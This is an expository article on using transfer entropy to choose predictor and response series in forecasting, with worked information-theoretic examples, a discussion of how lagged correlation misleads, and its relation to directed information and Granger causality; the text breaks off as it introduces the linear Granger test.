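# Transfer entropy for choosing predictor and response variables in forecasting, and its relation to Granger causality

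## The selection problem and the information measures it needs

Transfer entropy measures how much the past of one time series reduces uncertainty about the next value of another, beyond the reduction from the second series' own past. Thomas Schreiber proposed it in *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000) to tell which of two coupled systems drives the other. Forecasters have since used it to choose, before fitting a model, which series to forecast and which to use as inputs. It is closely related to Granger causality, an older test that usually uses linear regressions to check whether the past of one series improves the prediction of another.

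The response variable, Y, is the series a forecaster wants to predict. A predictor variable, X, is a series whose past values go into the forecast. Variable selection means deciding which series enter the model, at which time delays and in which role. The roles are often clear without a statistic. For example, a grid operator forecasts electricity demand from temperature, not the reverse. But theory can leave other choices open. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, complained that economic theories are generally vague about the delays, even when they name the right variables. Some fields have hardly any theory. García-Medina and González Farías (2020), in *Transfer entropy as a variable selection methodology of cryptocurrencies*, studied hourly prices of 100 cryptocurrencies over six months of 2018 and found few economic models for deciding which coins should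 predict which. A hundred series make 9,900 ordered pairs, too many to settle by intuition.

### Two selection tasks

More often, the response is already given and the forecaster looks for predictors. Ng, in *Variable Selection in Predictive Regressions*, reviews methods for forecasting a single series when many others might help. *What drives bitcoin?* (2021), for example, looks for drivers of the direction of Bitcoin's price. *Probabilistic Forecasting of Climate Policy Uncertainty* (2025) screens economic, financial and Google search series as predictors of one US index, using transfer entropy alongside three other methods.

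In the cryptocurrency study, any coin could have been a predictor, a response, or both. Assigning these roles requires a measure that can take different values for X→Y and Y→X, which a symmetric measure cannot. When the response is given, direction matters less, and the difficulty is overlap among the candidate predictors, because two that each look useful may be nearly identical.

### Stationarity, lags and the own-past baseline

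Every measure below depends on probabilities estimated from a single stretch of history, which works only if those probabilities stay the same throughout. A series is stationary if its statistical properties do not depend on when it is observed. The *ARIMA models* chapter of OTexts' online forecasting textbook gives the example of Google's closing share price in 2015, which was not stationary, although its daily changes were. The usual remedy is differencing, which replaces a series with the changes between consecutive values. García-Medina and González Farías likewise converted prices into hourly returns, and a standard test then supported stationarity for all 100 series.

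The lag of an input is the number of time steps between the input and the value it helps to forecast. If the value to forecast is Yₜ₊₁, then Xₜ is an input at lag 1 and Xₜ₋₁ is an input at lag 2. The history length is the number of past values of a series that a model or measure uses. A history of length k for Y is the block (yₜ, yₜ₋₁, …, yₜ₋ₖ₊₁).

Before any other series comes in, there is a forecast from Y alone. The autoregressive model of order k is the standard linear version:

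Yₜ₊₁ = c + φ₁Yₜ + φ₂Yₜ₋₁ + … + φₖYₜ₋ₖ₊₁ + εₜ₊₁

Here ε is an unpredictable shock. With k = 1, φ₁ = 1 and c = 0, this becomes a random walk, whose best forecast is the last observation. Granger and Newbold describe how a time series analyst splits a series into the part that its own past explains and a residual that it does not. Other series are useful only for predicting the residual, so the own-past model is the baseline that a predictor must improve on.

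### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a random variable:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

The sum runs over the possible values. Logarithms to base 2 give bits and natural logarithms give nats; one bit is 0.693 nats. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has a lower entropy, 0.469 bits (0.325 nats), because a guess of "heads" is usually right.

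Now take a series of zeros and ones in which each value repeats the one before with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. Over a long run zeros and ones are equally common, so someone who sees none of the history faces a full bit of uncertainty about the next value. Someone who has seen the current value faces only the biased coin. Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains once another variable is in view:

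H(Y|X) = −Σ p(x,y) log p(y|x)

For this "sticky" series, H(Yₜ₊₁|Yₜ) = 0.469 bits. The difference between the two entropies is the mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning the other:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = Σ p(x,y) log [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]

The mutual information between neighbouring values of the sticky series is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent, and unlike a correlation coefficient, it captures nonlinear dependence. It is also symmetric, I(X;Y) = I(Y;X), so it can't indicate direction. Conditional entropy doesn't indicate direction either. H(Y|X) and H(X|Y) usually differ, but Schreiber points out that their difference equals H(Y) − H(X), which depends only on how variable each series is by itself.

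The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares a true distribution p with an assumed one q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

It is the average cost, in extra bits or nats per observation, of encoding data with the wrong distribution in mind, and it is zero only when p and q agree. If the truth is the 90% coin and the assumption is a fair one, the cost is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.531 bits. With truth and assumption swapped the cost is 0.737 bits, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. When the distributions are themselves conditional on some x, one averages over x as well:

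D = Σ p(x,y) log [p(y|x) / q(y|x)]

The figure of 0.531 bits appears twice because mutual information is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the true joint distribution from the distribution that independence would imply. A forecaster who treats the sticky series as independent fair tosses uses q = ½ where the true probability is 0.9 or 0.1, and loses an extra 0.531 bits per value.

The entropy of a continuous variable, such as temperature or returns, grows without limit as the bins get finer, but the mutual information between two noisily related variables converges to a finite value, as Schreiber notes. For two jointly Gaussian variables with correlation r, that value is −½ ln(1 − r²) nats.

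### Conditioning and the Markov property

Conditional mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about Y from learning X when a third variable Z is already in view:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z) = Σ p(x,y,z) log [p(y|x,z) / p(y|z)]

Conditioning can remove a dependence completely. In the sticky series, Yₜ₋₁ and Yₜ₊₁ agree if the series repeats twice or switches twice, which happens with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Their mutual information is 0.320 bits. But once Yₜ is known, Yₜ₋₁ adds no information about Yₜ₊₁, so I(Yₜ₊₁;Yₜ₋₁|Yₜ) = 0.

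Conditioning can also create a dependence. Let X and Z be independent fair coins, and let Y be 1 exactly when they differ. X alone gives no information about Y, so I(X;Y) = 0, but X and Z together determine Y, so I(X;Y|Z) = 1 bit. The textbook section *Selecting predictors* similarly warns that it is invalid to drop a candidate predictor because its scatterplot against the response looks flat, partly because other predictors may be hiding the relationship.

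The sticky series has the Markov property of order 1. In general, a series has the Markov property of order k if its last k values contain everything that its past can offer about the next one:

p(yₜ₊₁ | yₜ, …, yₜ₋ₖ₊₁) = p(yₜ₊₁ | yₜ, …, yₜ₋ₖ₊₁, yₜ₋ₖ, …)

Given the last k values, the conditional mutual information between the older values and the next value is zero. The remaining uncertainty, H(Yₜ₊₁ | yₜ, …, yₜ₋ₖ₊₁), is the entropy rate, which even a perfect forecaster using only Y's past faces at every step. The baseline therefore needs a history of k values. If k is set too low, Y's own past looks less useful than it is, and another series may appear to add information that Y's past already contains.

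### Why lagged correlation and lagged mutual information mislead

The correlation or mutual information between Xₜ and Yₜ₊₁ is an obvious measure for screening predictors, but neither accounts for Y's own past. The time shift does supply a direction, because I(Xₜ;Yₜ₊₁) need not equal I(Yₜ;Xₜ₊₁).

Suppose X is only a delayed copy of the sticky series, Xₜ = Yₜ₋₁. Then Xₜ and Yₜ₊₁ share the 0.320 bits just computed, so screening by lagged mutual information would select X as a predictor of Y. But X does not improve the forecast if Yₜ is already known.

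*Memory Matters* (McGraw and Barnes, 2018) describes a similar case in climate data, involving land temperatures in the Americas and El Niño, the recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific. Decades of research indicate that the ocean drives the land temperatures at these time scales. A regression of land temperature on earlier ocean values finds this link up to seven months ahead, but a regression of ocean values on earlier land temperatures produces a nearly identical map, as if land temperatures drove El Niño. The ocean index has a correlation of 0.91 with its own value a month before. Land temperature reflects the ocean's recent state, and that state persists long enough for land temperature to appear to forecast the ocean.

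To see how often this happens, they simulated a driver with adjustable memory and a response that was the same driver, delayed and with noise added. They tested the wrong direction, from response to driver, in 5,000 runs per setting. With a driver autocorrelation of only 0.5, lagged regression gave a significant relationship in 10% to 100% of runs, depending on the noise. A comparison against the driver's own past did so in about 5%, the rate expected from the significance level. In the true direction, the stricter comparison missed the link somewhat more often than lagged regression when memory was strong and noise moderate, but it still found the link in at least 70% of runs.

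Shared inputs produce the same illusion without any influence between the series. Runge, Petoukhov and Kurths, in *Quantifying the Strength and Delay of Climatic Interactions*, analyse two linear series:

Xₜ₊₁ = aXₜ + shock

Yₜ₊₁ = bYₜ + cXₜ + shock

Suppose c = 0, so that X has no effect on Y, but the simultaneous shocks to X and Y have correlation ρ, as when the same weather system hits two places. If a = b, the correlation between Xₜ and Yₜ₊ₕ is ρaʰ. With a = 0.9 and ρ = 0.6, it is 0.54 at lag 1 and 0.35 at lag 5, and the lag-1 mutual information is 0.17 nats. Yet Xₜ does not improve a forecast that already uses Yₜ, because Yₜ₊₁ is 0.9Yₜ plus a new shock that is independent of the past.

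Even when the influence is real, memory distorts its apparent size and timing. With c = 0.1, b = 0.9 and independent shocks of equal size, the formula that Runge and colleagues derive gives a peak correlation of 0.04 at the correct lag of 1 if X has no memory (a = 0). If a is 0.95, the peak is 0.69 at lag 6, although the effect of X on Y has the same strength and lag as before. Choosing the lag from the peak of a cross-correlation plot would then put the wrong lag into the model.

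In these examples the lagged dependence is real but useless. Slow, unrelated series cause a different problem, because their true dependence is zero but looks large in the sample. *A Brief History of Time Series Econometrics* traces the warning to Yule, who in 1926 wrote of "nonsense correlations" between drifting series. Granger and Newbold generated pairs of independent random walks, each 50 steps long, and regressed one on the other. A standard test at the 5% level found a significant relationship about three-quarters of the time. With five unrelated random walks as predictors, the figure was 96%. Their regressions used simultaneous values, but shifting a random walk by one step hardly changes it, so lagged values should give similar results. After differencing, the false positive rate fell to between 2% and 10%.

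Independent series can be strongly correlated even when they are not random walks. For two independent stationary series of 20 observations, each with an autoregressive coefficient of 0.9, the expected squared correlation is 0.47. Each observation depends heavily on the one before it, so the 20 together contain far less evidence than 20 independent observations would. More data reduces this problem for stationary series, but not for regressions between random walks. According to the Economics Network's *Cointegration and spurious regression*, Phillips showed in 1986 that the share of variance such a regression appears to explain stays random however long the sample.

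Replacing correlation with mutual information does not solve these problems. Schreiber simulated a ring of 100 chaotic units, each influenced only by its neighbour on one side. At one coupling strength, the units alternated strictly between two states. The lagged mutual information between neighbours was then 1 bit, even though each unit's current state fully determined its next one, so knowing the neighbour's state could not improve the prediction. In a second lattice, recorded as zeros and ones, the lagged mutual information was zero even though the units were coupled. The coupling made a 1 more likely only when a unit and its neighbour currently differed, as in a noisy version of the two-coin example above. Screening by lagged mutual information can therefore discard useful predictors as well as admit useless ones.

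A shared input can make one series useful for predicting another, even if neither affects the other. Amblard and Michel (2012), in *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory*, quote Norbert Wiener's 1956 example of temperatures in Albany, which may help to predict those in Boston because weather generally moves from west to east. The same air reaches Albany first, but Albany does not heat Boston. A good selection criterion should still keep Albany's readings if they improve on a forecast from Boston's own record. A station further west might make those readings redundant, so Amblard and Michel treat any such finding as relative to the set of series observed.

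## Transfer entropy as a departure from the generalised Markov property

To account for Y's own past, Schreiber started from transition probabilities, which are the probabilities of Y's next value given its recent values. He then measured how much these probabilities change when they are also conditioned on X's past.

### The definition

Write yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ for the last k values of Y and xₜ⁽ˡ⁾ for the last l values of X. The generalised Markov property is the condition

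p(yₜ₊₁ | yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾) = p(yₜ₊₁ | yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾, xₜ⁽ˡ⁾)

The generalised Markov property holds when X's past adds no information about Y's next value beyond what Y's past already provides. Forecasters who leave X out of a model because they think it won't improve the forecast are assuming that this property holds.

Schreiber treats the property as an assumption and measures how wrong it is. Fix one pair of histories. The true distribution of the next value is then the right-hand side of the equation and the assumed distribution is the left-hand side, so the Kullback-Leibler divergence is

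Σ p(yₜ₊₁ | yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾, xₜ⁽ˡ⁾) log [p(yₜ₊₁ | yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾, xₜ⁽ˡ⁾) / p(yₜ₊₁ | yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾)]

with the sum running over the possible next values. Some histories are common and others rare, so the next step is to average over them, weighting each pair by its probability. The weight times the conditional probability in front of the logarithm is a joint probability, and the average is the transfer entropy:

T(X→Y) = Σ p(yₜ₊₁, yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾, xₜ⁽ˡ⁾) log [p(yₜ₊₁ | yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾, xₜ⁽ˡ⁾) / p(yₜ₊₁ | yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾)]

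The sum now runs over next values and histories together. Schreiber notes that for continuous series, transfer entropy, like mutual information, converges as the bins get finer unless the coupling is deterministic, in which case it grows without limit.

### Equivalent forms, and why it is never negative

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the sum splits in two. The part with p(yₜ₊₁ | yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾, xₜ⁽ˡ⁾) is minus a conditional entropy. In the other part X appears only in the joint probability, and summing over it leaves a conditional entropy that involves Y alone. Therefore

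T(X→Y) = H(Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾) − H(Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾, Xₜ⁽ˡ⁾)

This is the uncertainty about Y's next value that remains after its own past, minus what remains after both pasts. By the definition of conditional mutual information it is also

T(X→Y) = I(Xₜ⁽ˡ⁾ ; Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾)

The lagged mutual information of the previous section was I(Xₜ;Yₜ₊₁). Transfer entropy differs from it only in conditioning on Y's past.

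The proof that it cannot be negative needs one fact about logarithms: ln u ≤ u − 1, with equality only at u = 1. For one pair of histories, let p be the true distribution of the next value and q the assumed one. Summing over the values that p allows,

−D(p‖q) = Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ p (q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p ≤ 0

So D(p‖q) is at least zero, and it equals zero only if q = p throughout. Transfer entropy is an average of such divergences with positive weights, so it is never negative. It is zero only if the divergence is zero for every pair of histories that can occur, which is the generalised Markov property. Conversely, if the property holds, every ratio in the sum is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so transfer entropy is zero.

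The entropy form also implies that, for a series Y with discrete values, T(X→Y) cannot exceed H(Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾), because X can't remove more uncertainty than Y's past leaves. The past of the sticky series, which repeats its last value 90% of the time, leaves 0.325 nats of uncertainty, so the transfer entropy from any predictor to it can't be higher than that.

T(X→Y) and T(Y→X) differ because the first is about forecasting Y given Y's past, and the second is about forecasting X given X's past. Both can be positive, and they normally are when the two series feed back into each other.

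Schreiber also allows for a common driver. If a third series Z might explain the link, its past can go into both conditions, which gives the conditional transfer entropy:

T(X→Y|Z) = H(Yₜ₊₁ | Y's past, Z's past) − H(Yₜ₊₁ | Y's past, X's past, Z's past)

In Wiener's weather example, if Z is a station west of both cities, this would measure what Albany's readings add to a Boston forecast that already uses the records from Boston and the western station.

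### A worked example

*Transfer Entropy as a Log-likelihood Ratio* (Barnett and Bossomaier, 2012) gives a pair of binary series simple enough to work out by hand. At each step, Y takes X's previous value with probability θ = 0.4 and is otherwise set by a fair coin toss. X takes Y's previous value with probability φ = 0.6 and is otherwise set by a separate fair coin toss.

We take k = l = 1. Y's next value equals Xₜ whenever Y copies, and half the time when Y tosses the coin, so it matches Xₜ with probability θ + (1 − θ)/2 = (1 + θ)/2 = 0.7 and differs with probability (1 − θ)/2 = 0.3. Neither probability depends on Yₜ.

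Without X, the symmetry of the set-up makes all four combinations of (Xₜ, Yₜ) equally likely in the long run. Yₜ therefore carries no information about Xₜ, and a forecaster who has only Yₜ must give each outcome a probability of ½. For every pair of histories the true distribution is 0.7 and 0.3 where the assumed one is ½ and ½, so all four divergences are equal and the average is simply their common value:

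T(X→Y) = ½(1+θ) ln[½(1+θ)/½] + ½(1−θ) ln[½(1−θ)/½]

= ½(1+θ) ln(1+θ) + ½(1−θ) ln(1−θ)

With θ = 0.4, this is 0.7 ln 1.4 + 0.3 ln 0.6 = 0.236 − 0.153, or about 0.082 nats. The other direction has the same formula with φ in place of θ, which gives 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4, or about 0.193 nats.

The asymmetry comes from the copying probabilities. It can't come from one series being more variable than the other, because both have the same entropy, ln 2. For small θ the formula is close to θ²/2, so the relation is far from proportional, and halving a weak influence cuts the transfer entropy to about a quarter.

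### The gain in logarithmic score

Transfer entropy also has a direct meaning for forecasting. Suppose that a forecaster announces a probability for every possible next value, and that the score is the logarithm of the probability given to the value that then occurs. If the true distribution is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is

Σ p ln q = −H(p) − D(p‖q)

The divergence is never negative, so the best forecast is the true distribution, q = p, and its expected score is −H(p). Averaged over histories, the ideal forecast scores −H(Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾) if it uses only Y's past and −H(Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾, Xₜ⁽ˡ⁾) if it also uses X's past. The transfer entropy T(X→Y) is the second score minus the first.

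Quinn, Kiyavash and Coleman (2012), in *Directed Information Graphs*, prove this for a sequence of forecasts, with any number of other series available to both forecasters. The usual justification appeals to conditional independence, and they wanted one closer to Granger's original idea, which was about better prediction.

In the binary chain, a forecaster who knows only Yₜ gives each outcome a 50% probability and scores −0.693. A forecaster who also knows Xₜ gives a 70% probability that Yₜ₊₁ will equal Xₜ and scores −0.611. The difference is the 0.082 nats found above. Because e^0.082 is 1.086, the geometric mean of the probability given to the actual outcome rises by 8.6%, from 0.50 to 0.54.

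A gambler can turn this gain into money. Permuter, Kim and Weissman (2009), in *Interpretations of Directed Information in Portfolio Theory, Data Compression, and Hypothesis Testing*, consider a gambler who divides all their wealth among the horses in each race. Wealth grows fastest if the split follows the true conditional probabilities, and the extra growth rate from side information equals the information it carries about the winners. Suppose a bookmaker pays two for one on Y's next value. A gambler who sees only Yₜ splits the stake evenly and breaks even. One who also sees Xₜ stakes 70% on Y's next value matching Xₜ. The stake is then multiplied by 1.4 with probability 0.7 and by 0.6 with probability 0.3, so wealth grows by an average of 8.6% per round in the long run. For an investor in stocks, Permuter and colleagues show that the information is only an upper limit on the extra growth.

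The results above assume forecasts made with the true probabilities. If a fitted model has an average divergence from the true probabilities of D₁ with X included and D₀ without it, the actual gain in score from including X is T(X→Y) − D₁ + D₀. Adding a predictor usually means estimating more parameters, so D₁ may exceed D₀ by more than the transfer entropy, in which case including X makes the forecast worse.

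Whether transfer entropy reflects an improvement in forecasts also depends on how the forecasts are scored. Quinn and colleagues point out that with loss functions other than log loss, X may fail to improve forecasts of Y even though Y depends on it. For example, let X be a fair coin, and let Y be 1 with probability 0.9 when X's last value was 1 and with probability 0.7 when it was 0. The transfer entropy is 0.032 nats. But 1 is the more likely outcome in both cases, so a forecaster who must name a single outcome will be right equally often with or without X. Converting transfer entropy into a reduction in squared error takes a separate calculation, which is simple only in special cases such as Gaussian data.

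Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, argue that the logarithmic score is nevertheless special. They measure the benefit of side information as the drop in the lowest achievable expected loss. They require that this benefit not increase when the response is simplified without losing any of its information about the side information, for instance by merging two outcomes that the side information never helps to tell apart. When the response has three or more possible values, only the logarithmic score meets this requirement, up to a constant factor. The benefit is then mutual information, or conditional mutual information if the forecasts with and without the side information share some background data. When the response has only two possible values, many other losses also meet the requirement.

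The theorem is a good reason to prefer transfer entropy as a general-purpose measure. It is a weaker reason when the costs of forecasting errors are known. A power company whose costs are proportional to the square of its forecasting errors has no reason to give up squared error just because the measured benefit changes when outcomes are merged.

### How much of Y's past to include

The figures of 0.082 and 0.193 nats are correct for k = 1, but one value of Y's past is too short a history here. Yₜ₊₁ can copy Xₜ, which can be a copy of Yₜ₋₁, so Yₜ₊₁ depends on Yₜ₋₁ through Xₜ. Both copies happen with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and substituting 0.24 for θ in the formula above gives 0.029 nats of information about Yₜ₊₁ in Yₜ₋₁. With k = 1 the baseline omits this information, so the transfer entropy from X to Y includes it.

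| Own past values in the baseline | T(X→Y), nats | T(Y→X), nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.082 | 0.193 |
| 2 or more | 0.053 | 0.164 |

More than a third of X's apparent contribution was already in Y's own history. Using more than two values of that history changes nothing, because Yₜ₋₁ contains all the information that Y's past provides about Xₜ. One value can seem sufficient because the pair (X, Y) together has a memory of one step, but Y by itself does not.

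In the neuroscience literature, *Measuring Information-Transfer Delays* warns that underestimating how well Y predicts itself may make the transfer from X look too high. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) makes the same point about leaving a gap between the block of Y's past and the value to be predicted.

Using too short a history of Y usually overestimates the transfer entropy, but it can also underestimate it. *Efficient transfer entropy analysis of non-stationary neural time series* (2014) distinguishes two effects of conditioning on Y's past. Conditioning removes the information that Y's past already provides about its future, and it can also "decode" information from X that is unreadable without that past, as a key does in cryptography. The earlier two-coin example shows the second effect if we change it so that Yₜ₊₁ is 1 exactly when Xₜ, a fair coin toss, differs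 from Yₜ₋₁. The transfer entropy is then zero with k = 1 and ln 2 nats, or one bit, with k = 2. A forecaster who used k = 1 would therefore discard X, even though Xₜ and Yₜ₋₁ together determine Yₜ₊₁.

Lengthening the histories can lower the two conditional entropies but never raise them. *Concentration of empirical entropy and transfer entropy for non-regular chains* (2026) uses this to show that transfer entropy converges to a limit as both histories grow. But the two entropies may fall at different rates, so transfer entropy, which is their difference, can rise or fall before converging.

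One way to choose k is to use the active information storage of Y alone, which is the mutual information between its last k values and its next one, I(Yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾;Yₜ₊₁). *JIDT* (2014), which documents a software toolkit for such measures, describes it as the information from the past that is used in computing the next observation. With the true probabilities, it never falls as k grows, so a sensible k is where it stops rising. In the binary chain it is zero at k = 1 and 0.029 nats from k = 2 onwards, so stopping at the first lag that adds nothing would be too soon. *Interdependency and cascading failures in co-patenting and shareholding interfirm networks* (2024), which measures transfer between patent and shareholding networks, uses k = 5 because that maximised the storage. *Unifying Pairwise Interactions in Complex Dynamics* (2022) computes transfer entropy both with a fixed k of 1 or 2 and with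 a k of up to 10 chosen by the same criterion.

Barnett and Bossomaier instead suggest the Akaike or Bayesian information criterion, standard rules that reward a model's fit and penalise the number of parameters. Some penalty is necessary because the number of parameters grows quickly with the length of the histories. Two binary series have four possible pairs of histories when k = l = 1 and 1,024 when k = l = 5, and each pair has its own probability to estimate.

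### How much of X's past to include

Schreiber calls l = k and l = 1 the most natural choices and says the second is usually preferable for computational reasons. The study of firm networks goes further and argues that more than one value of the source is unnecessary unless the context demands it. This claim is too strong for variable selection. If X is a series of independent coin tosses and Y copies the value X had two steps earlier, then T(X→Y) with l = 1 is exactly zero. A forecaster would therefore reject X, although it is useful at lag 2.

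The firm-network study guards against this differently, by keeping l = 1 and varying the delay between source and target. This method finds a single delayed effect while requiring few probability estimates. It can miss an effect that depends on a combination of past values, such as a response to the change in X from one step to the next.

Using too short a history of X is less harmful than using too short a history of Y. With Y's history fixed, adding past values of X can only raise the transfer entropy or leave it unchanged, so too small an l may understate X's contribution but never overstate it.

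### The forecast horizon

Schreiber's definition is for a forecast one step ahead. For a forecast h steps ahead, one can replace yₜ₊₁ with yₜ₊ₕ and leave both histories ending at time t. *Lag-Specific Transfer Entropy for Root Cause Diagnosis and Delay Estimation*, a study of industrial sensors, gives this formula but criticises it for leaving the values of Y between t and t + h out of the baseline. Without them, the baseline predicts Y less well than it could, and the h with the highest transfer entropy may not be the true delay from X to Y.

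*Measuring Information-Transfer Delays* solves that problem by shifting only X. Y's history runs right up to the value before the one being predicted, and X's history ends u steps before it:

I(Xₜ₊₁₋ᵤ⁽ˡ⁾ ; Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾)

The paper proves that this quantity is largest when u equals the true delay.

The criticism applies to someone trying to find the delay of a physical process. A forecaster who must issue a prediction h steps ahead doesn't have the values in between, so the baseline is Y's past up to time t, and the formula with yₜ₊ₕ gives the gain in logarithmic score that X offers at that horizon. The shifted version is useful for choosing which lags of X to put into a one-step model.

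The best choice of predictor can depend on the forecast horizon. In the binary chain, X adds 0.053 nats of information about Y one step ahead, once the baseline properly includes Y's own past. Two steps ahead it adds nothing, because Yₜ₊₂ depends on Xₜ₊₁, which depends on Yₜ, and the forecaster already has Yₜ. Three steps ahead it adds about 0.003 nats. Forecasters should therefore retest a predictor chosen for next-day forecasts before using it for next-week ones.

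### Schreiber's examples

Schreiber tried the measure on two simulated systems, in which the direction of influence was known, and on one medical recording. Both simulations use the one-way ring of 100 units from the previous section:

xₙ₊₁ᵐ = f(ε xₙᵐ⁻¹ + (1 − ε) xₙᵐ)

Here m labels the unit, n is the time step, f is a chaotic map and ε is the coupling strength. Information can travel only towards higher m.

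In the first simulation, f is the tent map, which doubles values below 0.5 and sends any higher x to 2 − 2x. Schreiber recorded only whether each value was above or below 0.5. Lagged mutual information does not detect the coupling here, but transfer entropy was positive in the direction of coupling, where it grew in proportion to ε², as in the binary chain, and consistent with zero in the opposite direction. The curve that Schreiber fitted to the simulations, which used ten runs of 100,000 steps each, gives only about 0.002 bits at ε = 0.05. Few forecasters have that much data, so they will often fail to detect influences this weak.

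The second simulation uses the Ulam map, f(x) = 2 − x², with 10,000 steps and coupling strengths ε from 0 to 1. Lagged mutual information was larger in the true direction, but it was often clearly above zero in the false direction too. Transfer entropy in the false direction was consistent with zero at every coupling strength. Near ε = 0.18, where the units alternated between two states and lagged mutual information was one bit, transfer entropy was zero in both directions. Near ε = 0.82, the lattice stopped changing and both measures were zero. *Schreiber’s TE Article*, a notebook for the Python package infomeasure, repeats both simulations with public code and reaches the same conclusion about direction.

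The result at ε = 0.18 shows that transfer entropy does not measure the strength of a physical connection, since the coupling is still there and would matter if someone disturbed a unit. *Bits from Biology* notes more generally that transfer entropy captures only the effects of a source that the target's own past cannot predict. This is a limitation for a neuroscientist mapping connections, but it is desirable for variable selection.

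The medical data are the heart rate and breathing of a sleeping patient with sleep apnea, recorded twice a second. Lagged mutual information was almost the same in both directions, but transfer entropy was higher from heart to breath than from breath to heart over a wide range of resolutions. This fits the patient's breathing pattern, which came in bursts that seemed to begin when the heart rate crossed a threshold. The evidence is weaker than that from the simulations because it comes from one patient and Schreiber did not test whether the difference could be due to chance. He also notes that both signals could be responding to a common external trigger.

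### Directed information and earlier versions

Information theorists had arrived at nearly the same quantity decades earlier. *Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Hans Marko's work in the 1960s on two-way communication between systems. Marko's "directed transinformation" is transfer entropy with unlimited histories, defined as the limit of I(Xⁿ;Yₙ₊₁|Yⁿ) as n grows, where Xⁿ stands for the first n values of X. He applied it to the behaviour of two monkeys and used the flow in each direction to describe which animal dominated. Amblard and Michel list further versions, including one by the econometrician Gouriéroux and colleagues in 1987, which also started from a Markov assumption and a Kullback-Leibler divergence.

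James Massey adapted Marko's idea in 1990 to study communication channels with feedback, and defined the directed information as

I(Xⁿ→Yⁿ) = Σ I(Xⁱ ; Yᵢ | Yⁱ⁻¹)

with the sum running over i from 1 to n. It differs from transfer entropy in two ways. It adds up over the whole record, where transfer entropy is an amount per step. And Xⁱ includes the present value Xᵢ, where transfer entropy stops at Xᵢ₋₁. Quinn and colleagues explain that including the present makes sense for a channel, whose input is known to cause its output. For stationary series with long histories, the rate of directed information is the transfer entropy plus an instantaneous term, I(Xᵢ;Yᵢ | both pasts).

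An example from Permuter and colleagues shows how much the instantaneous term can matter. Two horses race repeatedly, and the last winner wins again with probability 0.9. Before each race, a gambler gets a tip that is right 90% of the time. By their formula, the tips are worth 0.146 nats per race, but the transfer entropy from tips to winners is zero because an old tip is useless once the result of that race is known. Forecasters meet the same situation when one series comes out before another for the same period, as when a survey appears weeks before the official figure. If Xₜ₊₁ is available by the time the forecast of Yₜ₊₁ is due, it belongs among the inputs, and one should shift X by a step before computing the transfer entropy.

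The decomposition can also be used to check the history lengths. With long enough histories, the transfer entropies in the two directions and the instantaneous term add up to the total information that the two series share per step. In the binary chain, the instantaneous term is zero because the random choices in X and Y are independent, and the total is 0.053 + 0.164 = 0.217 nats. The values for k = 1 add up to 0.275 nats, which is more than the two series share.

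## Granger causality and where transfer entropy coincides with it

Economists had been comparing forecasts of Y with and without X's past for three decades before Schreiber's paper. The idea goes back to Norbert Wiener's 1956 paper on the theory of prediction, whose examples included brain waves and the temperatures in Albany and Boston. Clive Granger recalled in his Nobel lecture that the physicist Dennis Gabor pointed him to Wiener's paper in 1959. Granger turned the idea into a definition and a test, best known from his 1969 paper.

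### Granger's two definitions

Granger assumed that a cause comes before its effect and contains information about the effect that no other series has. Let Ωₜ stand for all the information available at time t, and Ωₜ∖X for the same information without the past of X. In the 1969 definition, X causes Y if leaving out X makes the error variance of the best forecast larger:

σ²(Yₜ₊₁ | Ωₜ) < σ²(Yₜ₊₁ | Ωₜ∖X)

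Granger's later definition, set out in 1980, replaces the error variance with the whole distribution. X causes Y if, for some set A of possible values,

P(Yₜ₊₁ ∈ A | Ωₜ) ≠ P(Yₜ₊₁ ∈ A | Ωₜ∖X)

Amblard and Michel (2009), in *Relating Granger causality to directed information theory for networks of stochastic processes*, point out that Granger meant Ωₜ to be "all the information available in the universe". No one has all that information, so in practice Ωₜ is the past of the observed series.

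The forecast with the smallest squared error is the conditional mean, so the 1969 definition defines causality in mean. The later definition defines causality in distribution. X can change the distribution of Yₜ₊₁ without changing its mean, but if X leaves the distribution unchanged, it also leaves the mean unchanged. Amblard and Michel's 2012 review reverses this implication.

If Ωₜ contains only the last k values of Y and the last l values of X, non-causality in distribution is the same as the generalised Markov property from the previous section. So, for these histories, T(X→Y) = 0 exactly when X does not Granger-cause Y in distribution.

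In his online notebook *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi writes that these measures are basically what Granger should have meant, and that defining Granger causality through linear predictors caused confusion. The criticism is fair of common practice, but Granger's later definition does not mention linear predictors.

### The linear test and Geweke's measure

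In practice, "Granger causality" usually refers to a comparison of two linear regressions. One uses only Y's past:

Yₜ₊₁ = c + α₁Yₜ + … + αₖYₜ₋ₖ₊₁ + ηₜ₊₁

The other adds X's past:

Yₜ₊₁ = c′ + α′₁Yₜ + … + α′ₖYₜ₋ₖ₊₁ + β₁Xₜ + … + βₗXₜ₋ₗ₊₁ + εₜ₊₁

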